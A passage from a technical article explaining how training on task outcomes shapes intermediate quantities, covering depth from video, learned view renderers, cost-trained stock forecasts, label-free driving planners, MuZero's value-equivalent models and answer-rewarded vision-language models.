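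The downstream part is again a fixed rule, and for a still scene it is almost exactly correct. A wrong depth gives the wrong colour where a surface has texture, but on a blank wall many depths give the same colour, so Godard and colleagues add a small penalty for abrupt changes in depth where the image itself has no edge. The method also assumes that a surface looks the same from both positions, so it fails on shiny surfaces, where reflections move differently from the surface.

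### Why a single camera can't supply the scale

Suppose every depth and the camera's shift are twice as large. Then $D(p)$ becomes $2D(p)$ and $t$ becomes $2t$, so the whole bracket doubles. The division by distance cancels the 2, and every pixel lands where it did before. The same holds for any positive factor. The smoothness penalty is also unchanged, because it uses depths divided by their average. A toy street filmed by a slowly moving toy car produces the same video as a real street, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

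If a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a point 10 metres away shifts by 700 × 0.5 / 10 = 35 pixels. A point 20 metres away shifts by the same amount if the camera moves one metre. The video shows the shift but not how far away the point is or how far the camera moved.

Two cameras side by side solve this, because someone can measure the gap between them once. The depth is the gap times the focal length, divided by the shift in pixels. *CCNeXt* (2025) uses this formula with a gap of 0.54 metres. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a shift of 35 pixels now corresponds to only one depth, 0.54 × 700 / 35 = 10.8 metres. Any other known length in the scene would also work, such as the distance the car has driven between frames.

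This is a milder fault than a shortcut that merges two digits, because the ratios between depths in an image are preserved and a single scale factor per image recovers the actual depths. Researchers therefore multiply each predicted depth map by the ratio of the measured median depth to the predicted median before computing the error. The published accuracy of video-trained systems is measured after this correction, which a car on the road can't make without another source of distance measurements.

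### Why a car that keeps pace seems infinitely far away

The geometry treats everything in view as standing still, so the loss has to explain the movement of an object by changing its depth. Let the camera drive forward by $t$ between frames, and let a car at true depth $Z$ drive forward by $m$. The gap between them shrinks by $t - m$, so the car's image grows by the factor $Z/(Z-(t-m))$. A parked object at depth $\tilde Z$ would grow by $\tilde Z/(\tilde Z - t)$. The two look alike if

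$$\tilde Z = Z\,\frac{t}{t-m}$$

For a car that is really 10 metres away, the depth that best explains the video is:

| Motion of the other car | Depth that fits |
|---|---|
| Oncoming at the camera's speed | 5 metres |
| Parked | 10 metres |
| Half the camera's speed, same direction | 20 metres |
| Nine tenths of the camera's speed | 100 metres |
| The camera's speed | Infinite |

A car that keeps pace with the camera stays the same size and in the same place in the image, as only a very distant parked object would, so its true depth gives a worse loss than a false, very large one. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Learning in Dynamic Scenes* (2020) points out that following another car at about the same speed is common in driving video. The finished network estimates depth from one image, which doesn't show whether a particular car is moving, so training gives it a bias for that type of object,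 as *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Monocular Video* (2018) acknowledged. Godard and colleagues show depth maps with holes of infinite depth where the cars should be.

The remedy is to leave a pixel out of the loss if the second frame matches the first at least as well without any shift as with the predicted one. This mask removes objects that keep pace with the camera, and also whole frames in which the camera stands still. Without it, the error on the KITTI driving benchmark was 12.0% instead of 11.5%. A measure that weights large errors more heavily showed a bigger difference, 1.10 against 0.90, which is consistent with the mask preventing a few huge mistakes. The mask doesn't help with the car moving at half the camera's speed, which still appears twice as far away as it is.

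*Depth Prediction Without the Sensors* (2018) uses outside knowledge of a car's height to estimate its distance. If a car is about 1.5 metres tall and its image is 105 pixels high, a focal length of 700 pixels puts it at about 700 × 1.5 / 105 = 10 metres. A loss term keeps the predicted depth near this value and stops it from growing to infinity. This term needs the outline of each car, which has to come from another network.

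### How accurate depth from video is now

The figures below are average errors on KITTI as a percentage of the measured depth.

| System | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2017) | Video | 18.3% |
| Monodepth2 | Video | 11.5% |
| Monodepth2 | Pairs from two cameras | 10.9% |
| Flex-X-Large (2026) | Video | 9.3% |
| DORN (2018) | Measured depth | 7.2% |

The two-camera version of Monodepth2 did not need the image-by-image scale correction applied to the three video-trained systems, so it is the more impressive result for anyone who wants distances in metres.

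Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Driving Perception*, the source of the Flex-X-Large result, detect moving objects without labels. During training, the estimated depth of the background soon settles, while that of moving objects keeps changing. They compare depth maps from the start and end of a first round of training, mark the pixels that changed a lot, and train the depth network again with those pixels removed from the main loss. Without the second round, the error on KITTI was 10.0%. On Cityscapes, a set of busy street scenes, the finished system had an error of 9.1% on moving objects and 8.5% on the rest, compared with 11.9% and 8.0% for an earlier system. The bias from moving objects is now much smaller, at least on the kind of streets used for training.

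Recovering absolute scale from a single camera remains unsolved. *Signal Scaffolding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with only 1.5 million parameters to 10.2% error on KITTI, but that network also predicts depth only up to an unknown scale factor for each image.

*Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), reports that much of the field has turned to large models trained on depth data. Some of these learn from measured examples to estimate distances in metres, which the geometry of one moving camera cannot determine. Zhu and colleagues compared their system with one of the large models, Depth Anything V2, which gives relative depth. After scale and offset were fitted to the measurements for both, their system had an error of 6.3% on KITTI, against 7.0% for the largest version of Depth Anything V2, which has ten times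 as many parameters. But only their system had trained on KITTI video. On the outdoor photographs of Make3D, which were new to it, Flex-X-Large had an error of 27.9%. Some of that error is due to poor alignment between the photographs and the measurements, a flaw that Godard and colleagues warned about. The method is still a good choice for a small network that will be used in the same setting as its training video. I would not rely on it elsewhere without checking it against measured distances.

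### A learned renderer removes the anchor

The fixed geometry is the main reason the estimated depth matches the real scene, as systems without it show. *RayZer* (2025) trains a model to predict new views of a scene from unlabelled images. One network estimates the camera positions, and another network, instead of a geometric formula, uses them to draw the new view. The views are as good as or better than those of systems trained with labelled camera positions.

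The estimated positions, however, did not reliably describe a camera path. In *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025) took the positions that such models extracted from one video and used them to draw another scene. Both scenes should have shown the same camera path, but they did not. The networks had learned to use the "position" as an instruction for blending the available frames, which means nothing in a scene with different frames. As with the shuffled digit names, the downstream part was learned, so it could work with a code that did not have the intended meaning, though here the code was continuous.

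*E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) restores fixed geometry by building an explicit 3D model of the scene and drawing it with a fixed formula. The estimated camera positions became much more accurate, though training was harder and had to begin with images that overlap heavily. Mitchel and colleagues got positions that transfer without any built-in geometry. They hide complementary parts of the same two frames to make two pairs with the same camera motion but little shared content, and require the position from one pair to work for the other. In their tests, forcing the output into the mathematical form of a camera position made transfer worse. So fixed geometry is not the only way to give the output a meaning, and the output's format does not give it one. With either method, the model can no longer get a good loss by outputting a blending instruction.

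### Forecasts trained on the cost of decisions

Forecasting models are usually trained to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome. In decision-focused learning, they are trained to reduce the loss from decisions based on the forecast. A simple example is a shop that uses a demand forecast to decide how much stock to order.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Every missing unit costs 4 and every spare unit costs 1. The module reports a number $q$, and the shop orders exactly that many. The average cost is

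$$C(q) = 4\int_q^{100}\frac{d-q}{100}\,\mathrm{d}d + \int_0^q \frac{q-d}{100}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{(100-q)^2}{50} + \frac{q^2}{200}$$

One unit beyond $q$ saves 4 if demand exceeds $q$, which has probability $(100-q)/100$, and costs 1 otherwise. The expected saving equals the expected cost when $4(100-q) = q$, so the best choice is $q = 80$. A module trained on squared forecast error would instead output the mean demand, 50.

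| Report and order | Average cost | Average error as a forecast of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 30 too high |

The decision-trained module cuts the shop's costs by 36%. Its output is 30 units too high as a forecast of demand, and more data will not correct this, because the output also reflects the cost of errors. If a spare unit cost 4 and a missing one cost 1, the module would output 20 for the same demand.

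A manager who takes the name "demand forecast" literally may assume that 80 is the mean and add the usual safety margin of 30. But 80 already includes a margin for the same risk, and the resulting order of 110 is more than the shop can ever sell. The average cost is then 60, nearly as high as with no margin at all.

Subtracting 30 from every report would not fix the module in general, because the size of the drift depends on the uncertainty, which can't be recovered from a single number. Suppose Saturday's demand ranges from 0 to 100 and Monday's from 40 to 60. Both have a mean of 50, but the best orders are 80 and 56. Someone reading the reports would conclude that Saturdays are busier, when they are only less predictable.

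The shop could keep the forecast accurate by accounting for cost in a fixed rule that turns the forecast into an order. For demand spread evenly from 0 to twice its mean, the best order is 1.6 times the mean. If the ordering system multiplies the report by 1.6, training on cost gives a report of 50, the mean, because that leads to an order of 80. But if the rule is wrong, a module trained on cost will compensate by misreporting its own quantity. For example, if demand were always exactly 50, the module would learn to report 31.25 so that the system orders 50. The shop could instead leave the training alone and label the output a recommended order.

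### What kept each quantity close to the truth

Flow stayed recognisable in TOFlow because the alignment step uses the output as a distance in pixels. Doubling every shift would fetch the wrong colours nearly everywhere. Departing from the true motion could help only where that motion leads to a hidden surface or a noisy pixel. Action recognition had no such step, and flow probably stayed recognisable there mostly because the flow network was first trained on labelled flow, changed little afterwards, and was trained with a fixed recogniser.

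Depth estimates had the strongest constraints. In a still, textured scene, geometry constrains the relative depths in an image, and a measured distance between two cameras sets their scale in metres. If an object moves, these constraints fail for that object only. The stock forecast had no comparable constraint. It was linked to demand only through the cost of the order, and the order that minimizes cost is not the mean demand.

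For discrete values, a developer asks whether a wrong reading can do as well on the task as the right one. For continuous values, it is also worth asking whether the right one does best. A developer can check this with a small set of measured examples by replacing the module's output with the true values and seeing whether the task loss gets worse. If it does, as with the mean forecast of 50 or the true motion behind the triangle, more training on the task will not bring the output closer to the truth.

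## Driving and planning systems trained on behaviour alone

Researchers can check a network's estimates of optical flow, depth or demand against measured values. A driving network trained only to copy a human driver may produce no such estimates. It turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds, and any information it has about pedestrians or lanes stays in thousands of unnamed internal numbers. Some of these networks now score higher than planners trained with perception labels, but a good driving score is weak evidence of what the network perceives.

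### Three ways to train a driving network

The oldest design first trains perception on images in which people have marked vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, then passes the detected objects to a planner. Driving errors don't change the detector, so its boxes continue to represent the kinds of objects people marked. But the planner never receives anything the detector misses.

Joint training connects the two parts and trains them together, but keeps the losses on the perception labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, train their planner VeteranAD on the sum

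$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{map}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{boxes}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{path}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{choice}}$$

The first two loss terms compare its map and boxes with labelled ones. The third is the distance from the path the human drove, and the last trains the choice among twenty candidate paths. UniAD and VAD, two planners that later papers often use for comparison, also train on labelled objects and maps. In such systems the planner usually takes as input the internal features used to predict the boxes, so the label losses can make the boxes accurate without making the path depend on the boxes.

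The remaining design drops the perception losses. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a minimal version called BEV-Planner. It converts camera images into features arranged on a top-down map and predicts a path from them. Its only loss measures the distance between the predicted path and the path the car actually took, which any recorded drive supplies without extra labelling.

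Even when a network is also trained on labels, training it to drive affects what it perceives well. In *DriveMamba*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) increased their jointly trained decoder from 3 to 12 layers. The driving score on a small set of simulated routes rose from 51.1 to 66.5, while object detection over the whole scene fell from 34.8 to 33.1 (mean average precision, out of 100). But within five metres of the human's path, detection improved from 48.6 to 55.1. The whole-scene average hid the change in the region that mattered for the task, as it did with the flow around moving people.

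### Planning well without using the cameras

Researchers long tested planners on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives, by measuring how far the planned path was from the human driver's path. This is called open-loop testing because the plan has no effect on what happens next. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received no images. Its inputs were the car's ego status (its speed, acceleration and turning) and a command such as "turn left". The table gives averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

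| Planner | Ego status given | Distance from human path | Collisions | Plans that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| BEV-Planner | No | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |

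On the two usual measures, distance and collisions, the network without cameras matched the full planners. Almost three quarters of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. A large error in a rare scene has little effect on the average. If a planner is 0.3 metres off in 99 scenes and 10 metres off in the one where a child runs into the road, its average error is 0.4 metres.

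The recorded speed also contains information about the scene. If the human driver has just started braking for a pedestrian, the network can use the car's deceleration to predict that braking should continue, even if it doesn't detect the pedestrian. When the network drives by itself, no human has braked first, so this clue is missing.

Li and colleagues then fed blank images to a trained VAD that also received the ego status. Its object detection failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they instead set the car's speed to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd. The boxes VAD detects can therefore be faithful on normal images and still have almost no effect on the path, like the correctly read digits that had no influence on the predicted sum. Labels don't prevent this fault, since VAD had learned its boxes from them.

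The last column of the table is a new measure, how often each system hit the kerb, and it changes the ranking. Ego-MLP hit the kerb nearly twice as often as UniAD did when given the same ego status, since the car's speed doesn't show where the road ends. When neither system had the ego status, BEV-Planner, which was trained on the path alone, came much closer to the human driver's path than UniAD but hit the kerb more than twice as often.

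### Tests that the car's own speed can't pass

In closed-loop testing, the network drives a simulated car, and its own actions determine what it sees next. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, and its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. AD-MLP, a camera-free planner whose inputs include the car's past positions, had an average error of only 0.29 metres on nuScenes, but on Bench2Drive it got a driving score of 18 and completed none of the routes successfully. UniAD got a driving score of 46 and completed 16% of the routes successfully.

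Closed-loop driving explains only part of the drop. AD-MLP's open-loop error on Bench2Drive was already 3.64 metres, against 0.73 for UniAD, and Su and colleagues attribute the high error to the greater variety of driving in that data. Varied scenes can therefore expose the shortcut without a simulator. But open-loop error is a poor guide to which of two good planners drives better. The largest DriveMamba model planned paths further from the recorded ones than DriveTransformer did (0.70 metres against 0.62), yet had the higher driving score, 66.8 against 63.5.

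NAVSIM takes a middle course. It uses real recordings, leaves out trivial scenes such as driving at constant speed, and scores a four-second plan by its consequences:

$$\text{PDM score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort}$$

NC measures how well a plan avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a smooth, fast plan that leaves the road scores badly. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *NAVSIM*. Their camera-free network, which was given the ego status, scored 65.6, well below UniAD's 83.4. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths without reacting, so NAVSIM can't be used to test whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes.

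### Systems without perception labels, and what supervises them

"Without labels" usually means that nobody labelled objects in the driving data used for training. Information from human labels can still reach the planner in other ways.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a driving system that gets its perception targets from GroundingDINO, a network that finds objects named in a text prompt. GroundingDINO marks vehicles, pedestrians and barriers in the camera images, and UAD learns to predict which of 90 four-degree sectors around the car contain an object. UAD also learns to predict its own later internal state and to plan consistent paths when its overhead view of the scene is rotated. GroundingDINO was trained on human labels for other images, so UAD's perception targets still depend indirectly on human labelling.

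*World4Drive* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a latent world-model planner, which predicts how its own internal features will change as the car moves. The planner proposes several paths and predicts the future features for each. Training then selects the path whose prediction is closest to the features computed from the actual future frames. If the difference between predicted and actual features were the only loss, the network could reach zero error by computing the same features for every scene. The other losses prevent this, including one for the driven path and one for object outlines from Grounded-SAM, a pretrained segmentation system. The planner also uses distances from a pretrained depth network.

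*GGDriver* uses no perception targets, but it learns to rank its candidate paths by the benchmark's score. On NAVSIM, the benchmark's code computes that score, and Zhang and colleagues note that the data come with annotated maps and object boxes. The network isn't trained to predict the boxes, but the score it learns from reflects whether a path would hit one. On another benchmark, WOD-E2E, the scores come from human ratings of paths. GGDriver also starts from a pretrained image network and receives the ego status as input.

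| System | Perception or scoring targets, besides the driven path | Source of the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEV-Planner | None | None |
| UAD | Objects found by GroundingDINO | The detector's training images |
| World4Drive | Outlines from Grounded-SAM | The segmentation system's training images |
| GGDriver | Benchmark scores of candidate paths | Boxes and maps in NAVSIM, or human ratings |

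Each of the last three did about as well as planners trained with perception labels, or better:

| Test | No perception labels | With perception labels |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, distance and collisions | UAD: 0.90 m, 0.19% | UniAD: 1.03 m, 0.31% |
| CARLA Town05 Long, driving score | UAD: 71.6 | VAD: 30.3 |
| nuScenes, distance and collisions | World4Drive: 0.50 m, 0.16% | LAW: 0.49 m, 0.19% |
| NAVSIM, PDM score | GGDriver: 94.2 | VeteranAD: 90.2 |
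| Bench2Drive, driving score and success | GGDriver: 72.2, 45% | DriveMamba: 66.8, 38% |

The two nuScenes rows aren't comparable. Some researchers report the error at exactly one, two and three seconds, while others average over all the half-second steps up to each of these times, which roughly halves the figure. The comparison table in the World4Drive paper mixes the two methods, with 1.03 metres for UniAD and 0.72 for VAD. Measured the same way, UniAD is slightly better than VAD (0.69 against 0.72).

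Most of these pairs also differ in more than their labels. GGDriver's main addition is a step that looks up, for each candidate path, the detailed image regions the path would pass through. Without this step, GGDriver scored 88.2 on NAVSIM, about the same as DiffusionDrive, which uses perception labels and scored 88.1. The step raised GGDriver's score for staying on the drivable area from 93.0 to 99.0. The ego status could hardly have produced that gain, so the cameras clearly affect the plans. But adding the same step to DiffusionDrive also raised its score, to 90.1. GGDriver's advantage over older planners therefore comes more from how the network uses the images than from the lack of labels.

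A fairer test compares the same method with and without perception labels, which is possible for LAW, an earlier latent world-model planner. On nuScenes, LAW had an error of 0.49 metres and a collision rate of 0.19% with labels, and 0.61 metres and 0.30% without them. World4Drive closed this gap with the help of its pretrained networks.

UAD's experiments also suggest that knowledge about objects helps. When trained on the driven path alone, UAD had an error of 3.18 metres. Adding the detector's targets reduced this to 1.00, and adding the remaining losses reduced it to 0.90. BEV-Planner, also trained only on the path, reached 0.55 metres, or perhaps 1.1 by UAD's way of measuring, so the first figure understates what path-only training can do. The smaller comparisons are more convincing. When GroundingDINO searched only for vehicles, UAD's collision rate was 0.42%. Adding pedestrians reduced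 it to 0.34%, and adding barriers as well reduced it to 0.29%. Replacing the detector's boxes with human ones reduced the error only from 0.90 to 0.84 metres, so a good detector can replace most of the annotators' work.

### What can be asked when no output has a name

A planner that outputs only a path gives no description of pedestrians that could be faithful or unfaithful. Researchers can still test whether its internal state contains the information that a pedestrian is present, and whether the path depends on that information. Blanking the cameras is a crude test of dependence. To test whether the information is present, researchers use a probe, a small network trained on labelled examples to read a chosen quantity from the internal state of an already trained network.

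UAD's developers added a detection head trained on labelled 3D boxes, and the driving did not improve. The error rose from 0.90 to 0.93 metres and the collision rate from 0.19% to 0.25%. They conclude that the planner's features must already have contained the 3D information. But the same result could occur if the planner had no use for that information, or if the new loss competed with the old ones. Probing the original network for 3D information would be a more direct test.

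The clearest probing results come from simpler tasks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. A probe could read the contents of the squares from the network's internal state, and when the researchers edited that state, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, so the network was using the information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe was enough if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe can therefore fail because its labels are badly chosen, even when the network has learned the information.

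Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could usually recover the current junction. Yet the street map implied by the networks' routes included streets that don't exist, and networks trained on efficient routes often failed when forced to detour. Networks trained on random routes handled detours better. A successful probe on familiar routes evidently doesn't guarantee that the network has a usable map. None of these networks processed camera images, so the studies show only what training on behaviour can produce.

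### Value equivalence and MuZero

Some planners are designed to use an internal state that omits much of the scene. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans without being told the rules of the game. One network turns the observation into an internal state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next state. A third predicts from each state which actions are promising and the state's value, which is the total reward that will follow. A search procedure uses these networks to try out sequences of actions before choosing the next action.

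Training runs the model forward along the actions actually taken, for $K$ steps (five in the original system), and minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\big]$$

Here $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the predicted reward, value and action probabilities after $k$ steps. Their targets are the reward received ($u$), an estimate of the later rewards ($z$) and the action probabilities produced by the search ($\pi$). No term compares the internal state with the board or the screen. MuZero nevertheless matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

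Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) gave the underlying idea a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Take a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a set of functions $v$ that assign values to states. A learned model $\tilde m$ is value equivalent to the real environment $m$ if, for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in these sets and from every state $s$,

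$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde m,\pi}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The model must get this one number right and may be wrong about everything else. Larger sets leave fewer such models, and if they include all policies and all functions, only a model with the environment's true rewards and transitions remains. More varied demands thus narrow down the model, much as additional sums narrowed down the readings of a digit.

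Suppose a car meets either a long red light or a fallen tree, and during training it always takes a detour:

| Obstacle | Detour | Wait a minute, then drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 3 minutes lost | 1 minute lost |
| Fallen tree | 3 minutes lost | Road still blocked |

A model can use the same internal state for both obstacles and still predict the cost of the detour perfectly, which makes it value equivalent for the detour. It can merge them because the consequences are identical, which is also why the dashcam module could confuse pedestrians with red lights. If waiting is added to the planner's options, the model has to give the same prediction for both obstacles. That prediction must be wrong for at least one of them, so the planner can't rely on the model to decide whether to wait.

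In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) used MuZero's trained model to estimate the value of policies other than those it had followed in training. The estimates generalised poorly, which limits how much planning with the model can improve on the behaviour already learned. MuZero still plays well because its search favours actions to which the learned policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for these. However, this also steers the search away from the unusual plans that unusual situations require.

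In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a network to MuZero that redraws the game screen from the internal state. The predicted states became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, but the search could compensate for many of the errors. They trained this network together with the rest of the system, so their internal states may contain more of the scene than those of the original MuZero.

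A model that also has to predict what it will observe can learn from less experience. EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), is trained to make each predicted internal state match the one computed from the next real frame, much as World4Drive is. With about two hours of play per Atari game, its average score was nearly twice the human level. Without this extra loss, the score fell by more than half. The loss provides a training signal at every frame, while rewards are rare in many games.

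### The engineering dispute

Supporters of training without perception labels argue mainly that it scales better. Cars record their own paths automatically, while *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, which introduces UAD, considers it almost impossible to label billions of scenes precisely. *Latent-WAM* (2026) makes the same argument against perception annotations, citing large studies in which driving performance improved predictably with more data. *GGDriver* argues that labels also limit what a network learns to represent, because they shape the representation around what an annotator chose to mark and tie it to one dataset's sensors and categories. UAD also ran at 3.4 times the speed of UniAD.

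A related argument in robotics is that the quantities perception modules usually estimate may be the wrong ones. Tedrake (2024) argues in *Robotic Manipulation*, his MIT course notes, that an object's exact position and orientation are hard to estimate and often unnecessary for handling it. A robot can instead predict whether a particular grasp will succeed. This prediction still has a defined meaning, and the robot can test it by trying the grasp.

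Supporters of named modules reply that a path alone gives an engineer little to check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue for testing modules separately, which requires outputs whose errors someone can count. The UAD paper largely accepts this point. It regards a collision check against predicted 3D boxes as unavoidable in current products, and proposes adding a detection head trained on labelled boxes for that check. But training on labels doesn't guarantee safe driving. VeteranAD, trained on both maps and boxes, still ran off the road during a right turn in simulation, and its developers suggest adding explicit traffic rules.

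The evidence suggests that a network needs fewer training examples when it is given some knowledge of objects and distances, which doesn't always require new labels on the driving data. With its pretrained networks, World4Drive trained more than three times as fast as LAW. The theory and small experiments on learning from final answers alone also support this, but they don't show how large the advantage remains after millions of hours of driving.

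The current results support dropping perception labels if the aim is a better driving score, especially where a pretrained detector can replace them, but they don't justify removing the detector trained on labels from the car. A separate detector that can veto a path is useful even if the planner ignores its output, whereas boxes predicted by the planner's own network may miss the same hazards the planner misses. The veto should be tested separately, on scenes where the planner is about to hit something, because neither the driving score nor the detector's average accuracy measures how often the detector would intervene in time.

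## Models that state what they see and are rewarded for the answer

Some models write down what they see before they answer a question or choose an action. A vision-language model, which takes an image together with text, may write that a traffic light is red and then answer that the car should stop. The description is an intermediate quantity, like a reported digit, but made of sentences instead of values from a fixed list. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several responses to each question and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one. Responses in the right format usually earn a small reward too, but nothing checks the description.

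### How one reward reaches every statement

Suppose a photo shows a pedestrian crossing the road while the light is green, and the question is whether an approaching car should stop. The model writes five responses:

| Statement in the response | Responses | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light is red | 2 | Stop | 1 | +0.82 |
| A pedestrian is crossing | 1 | Stop | 1 | +0.82 |
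| The light is green | 2 | Go | 0 | −1.22 |

The last column comes from GRPO, the usual training algorithm, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, describe. It compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other responses to the same question:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Every word in a response gets that response's advantage. Training on this group therefore makes the false statement about a red light more likely and the true statement about a green light less likely. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this equal credit a key limitation of the method.

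Over many samples, some of these pushes cancel, because the same statement can appear in both right and wrong responses. If the model has to choose one of several statements, the average push on the score of statement $s$ is proportional to

$$\pi(s)\,\big[P(\text{right} \mid s) - P(\text{right})\big]$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the probability of writing $s$. A false statement therefore costs reward only if, for the same image and question, the answer is right less often after it than after the alternatives. Asking for the colour of the light would have this effect. If the answer is equally likely to be right whatever the description says, the average push is zero and the false statement can persist.

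This can easily happen because the network still has access to the image when it writes the answer. A vision-language model can call the light red and still base its answer on the pedestrian, whereas the rule that added two digits received only the reported digits.

The training signal also disappears when every response in a group gets the same reward. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all the responses will be right in 77% of groups of five, and the answer reward then can't favour one description over another.

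Xiao and colleagues report a geometry example in which a model based its reasoning on a right-angled triangle that was not in the figure but still guessed the correct answer. After training on answers alone, it still referred to a line that did not exist.

### What training on answers teaches about looking

Xiao and colleagues checked the perception of two such models on 50 problems, before and after answer-only training. For each model, the verdict on its perception changed on six problems. Four changed in one direction and two in the other for one model, and the split was five to one for the other model. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with six changes, only a six-to-zero split would have been, so the test can't rule out a moderate improvement. Their error count is more informative, with perception mistakes causing 68% to 78% of the wrong answers they examined after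 training.

In a larger experiment, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (*Same Reward, Different Skills*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with either the real figures or blank grey images. They tested both versions with real figures. Accuracy started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 points after training with real figures and by 12.5 points after training with grey images. For a 7-billion-parameter model, grey images produced 78% of the gain from real figures. Both 3-billion versions gained little when tested without figures, so a model can need figures to answer well even when this training included none.

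Ye and colleagues also tested separate visual skills on plots of labelled points. Accuracy at reading the value of a point marked with an arrow rose by about 14 percentage points whether the training images were real or grey. Accuracy at finding a point by its name rose by only 1.8 percentage points with real images and fell slightly with grey ones. In two longer runs that also trained the image encoder, geometry accuracy rose to about 44%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The larger model improved at finding named points by 3.5 percentage points, so the loss is not inevitable.

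They then built a task that can't be solved without looking at the image. A question might ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming the point. With the same kind of reward, the larger model's accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with grey images produced essentially none of this gain. Adding a caption from which the model could read the answer cut the gain after 30 steps from 32 percentage points to 12, although the model still received the real image.

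These results fit the earlier conclusion about shortcuts that what a model learns to perceive depends on which errors change the answer. But half the training questions asked which point was lowest, so the reward covered the intermediate quantity directly, not just the final answer. The experiment also measured whether the model could find points, not whether its written reasoning was true.

Training only on these plots lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 41.9%, from 50.9% for the untrained model. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots kept ordinary accuracy at 51.9% and still achieved more than 80% of the gain in finding points.

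### How often the descriptions are false

Estimates of how often models misdescribe images depend heavily on what counts as a false statement and who judges it.

| Study | What it scores | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | Sentences describing the image | Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.4% false |
| Yang and colleagues | Claims about objects and their positions | Object detector and depth estimator | 18% contradicted |
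| Li and colleagues | Existence of the objects mentioned | Image-text model and object detector | Score of 44 out of 100 |

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) tested ThinkLite-VL, a model trained to reason about images. To validate the judge they used, they compared its ratings with those of two people on 300 responses. The correlation was 0.93 for separating descriptions from reasoning, but only 0.69 for deciding whether the descriptions were true.

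In *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested InternVL3.5-8B on photographs of everyday scenes. Their method sets a claim aside if the visual evidence is too uncertain. On average, people found 82.1% of claims supported and the automatic judge found 81.8%, but they may have disagreed about individual claims.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the much lower score in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, where they tested an InternVL model on the same benchmark. For each object the model mentions, they combine confidence scores from two networks and count the object as absent if the result is below 0.4. If both networks miss an object that is in the photo, the model's mention of it therefore counts as false. Some of the gap between the studies probably comes from differences in the judges rather than in the models.

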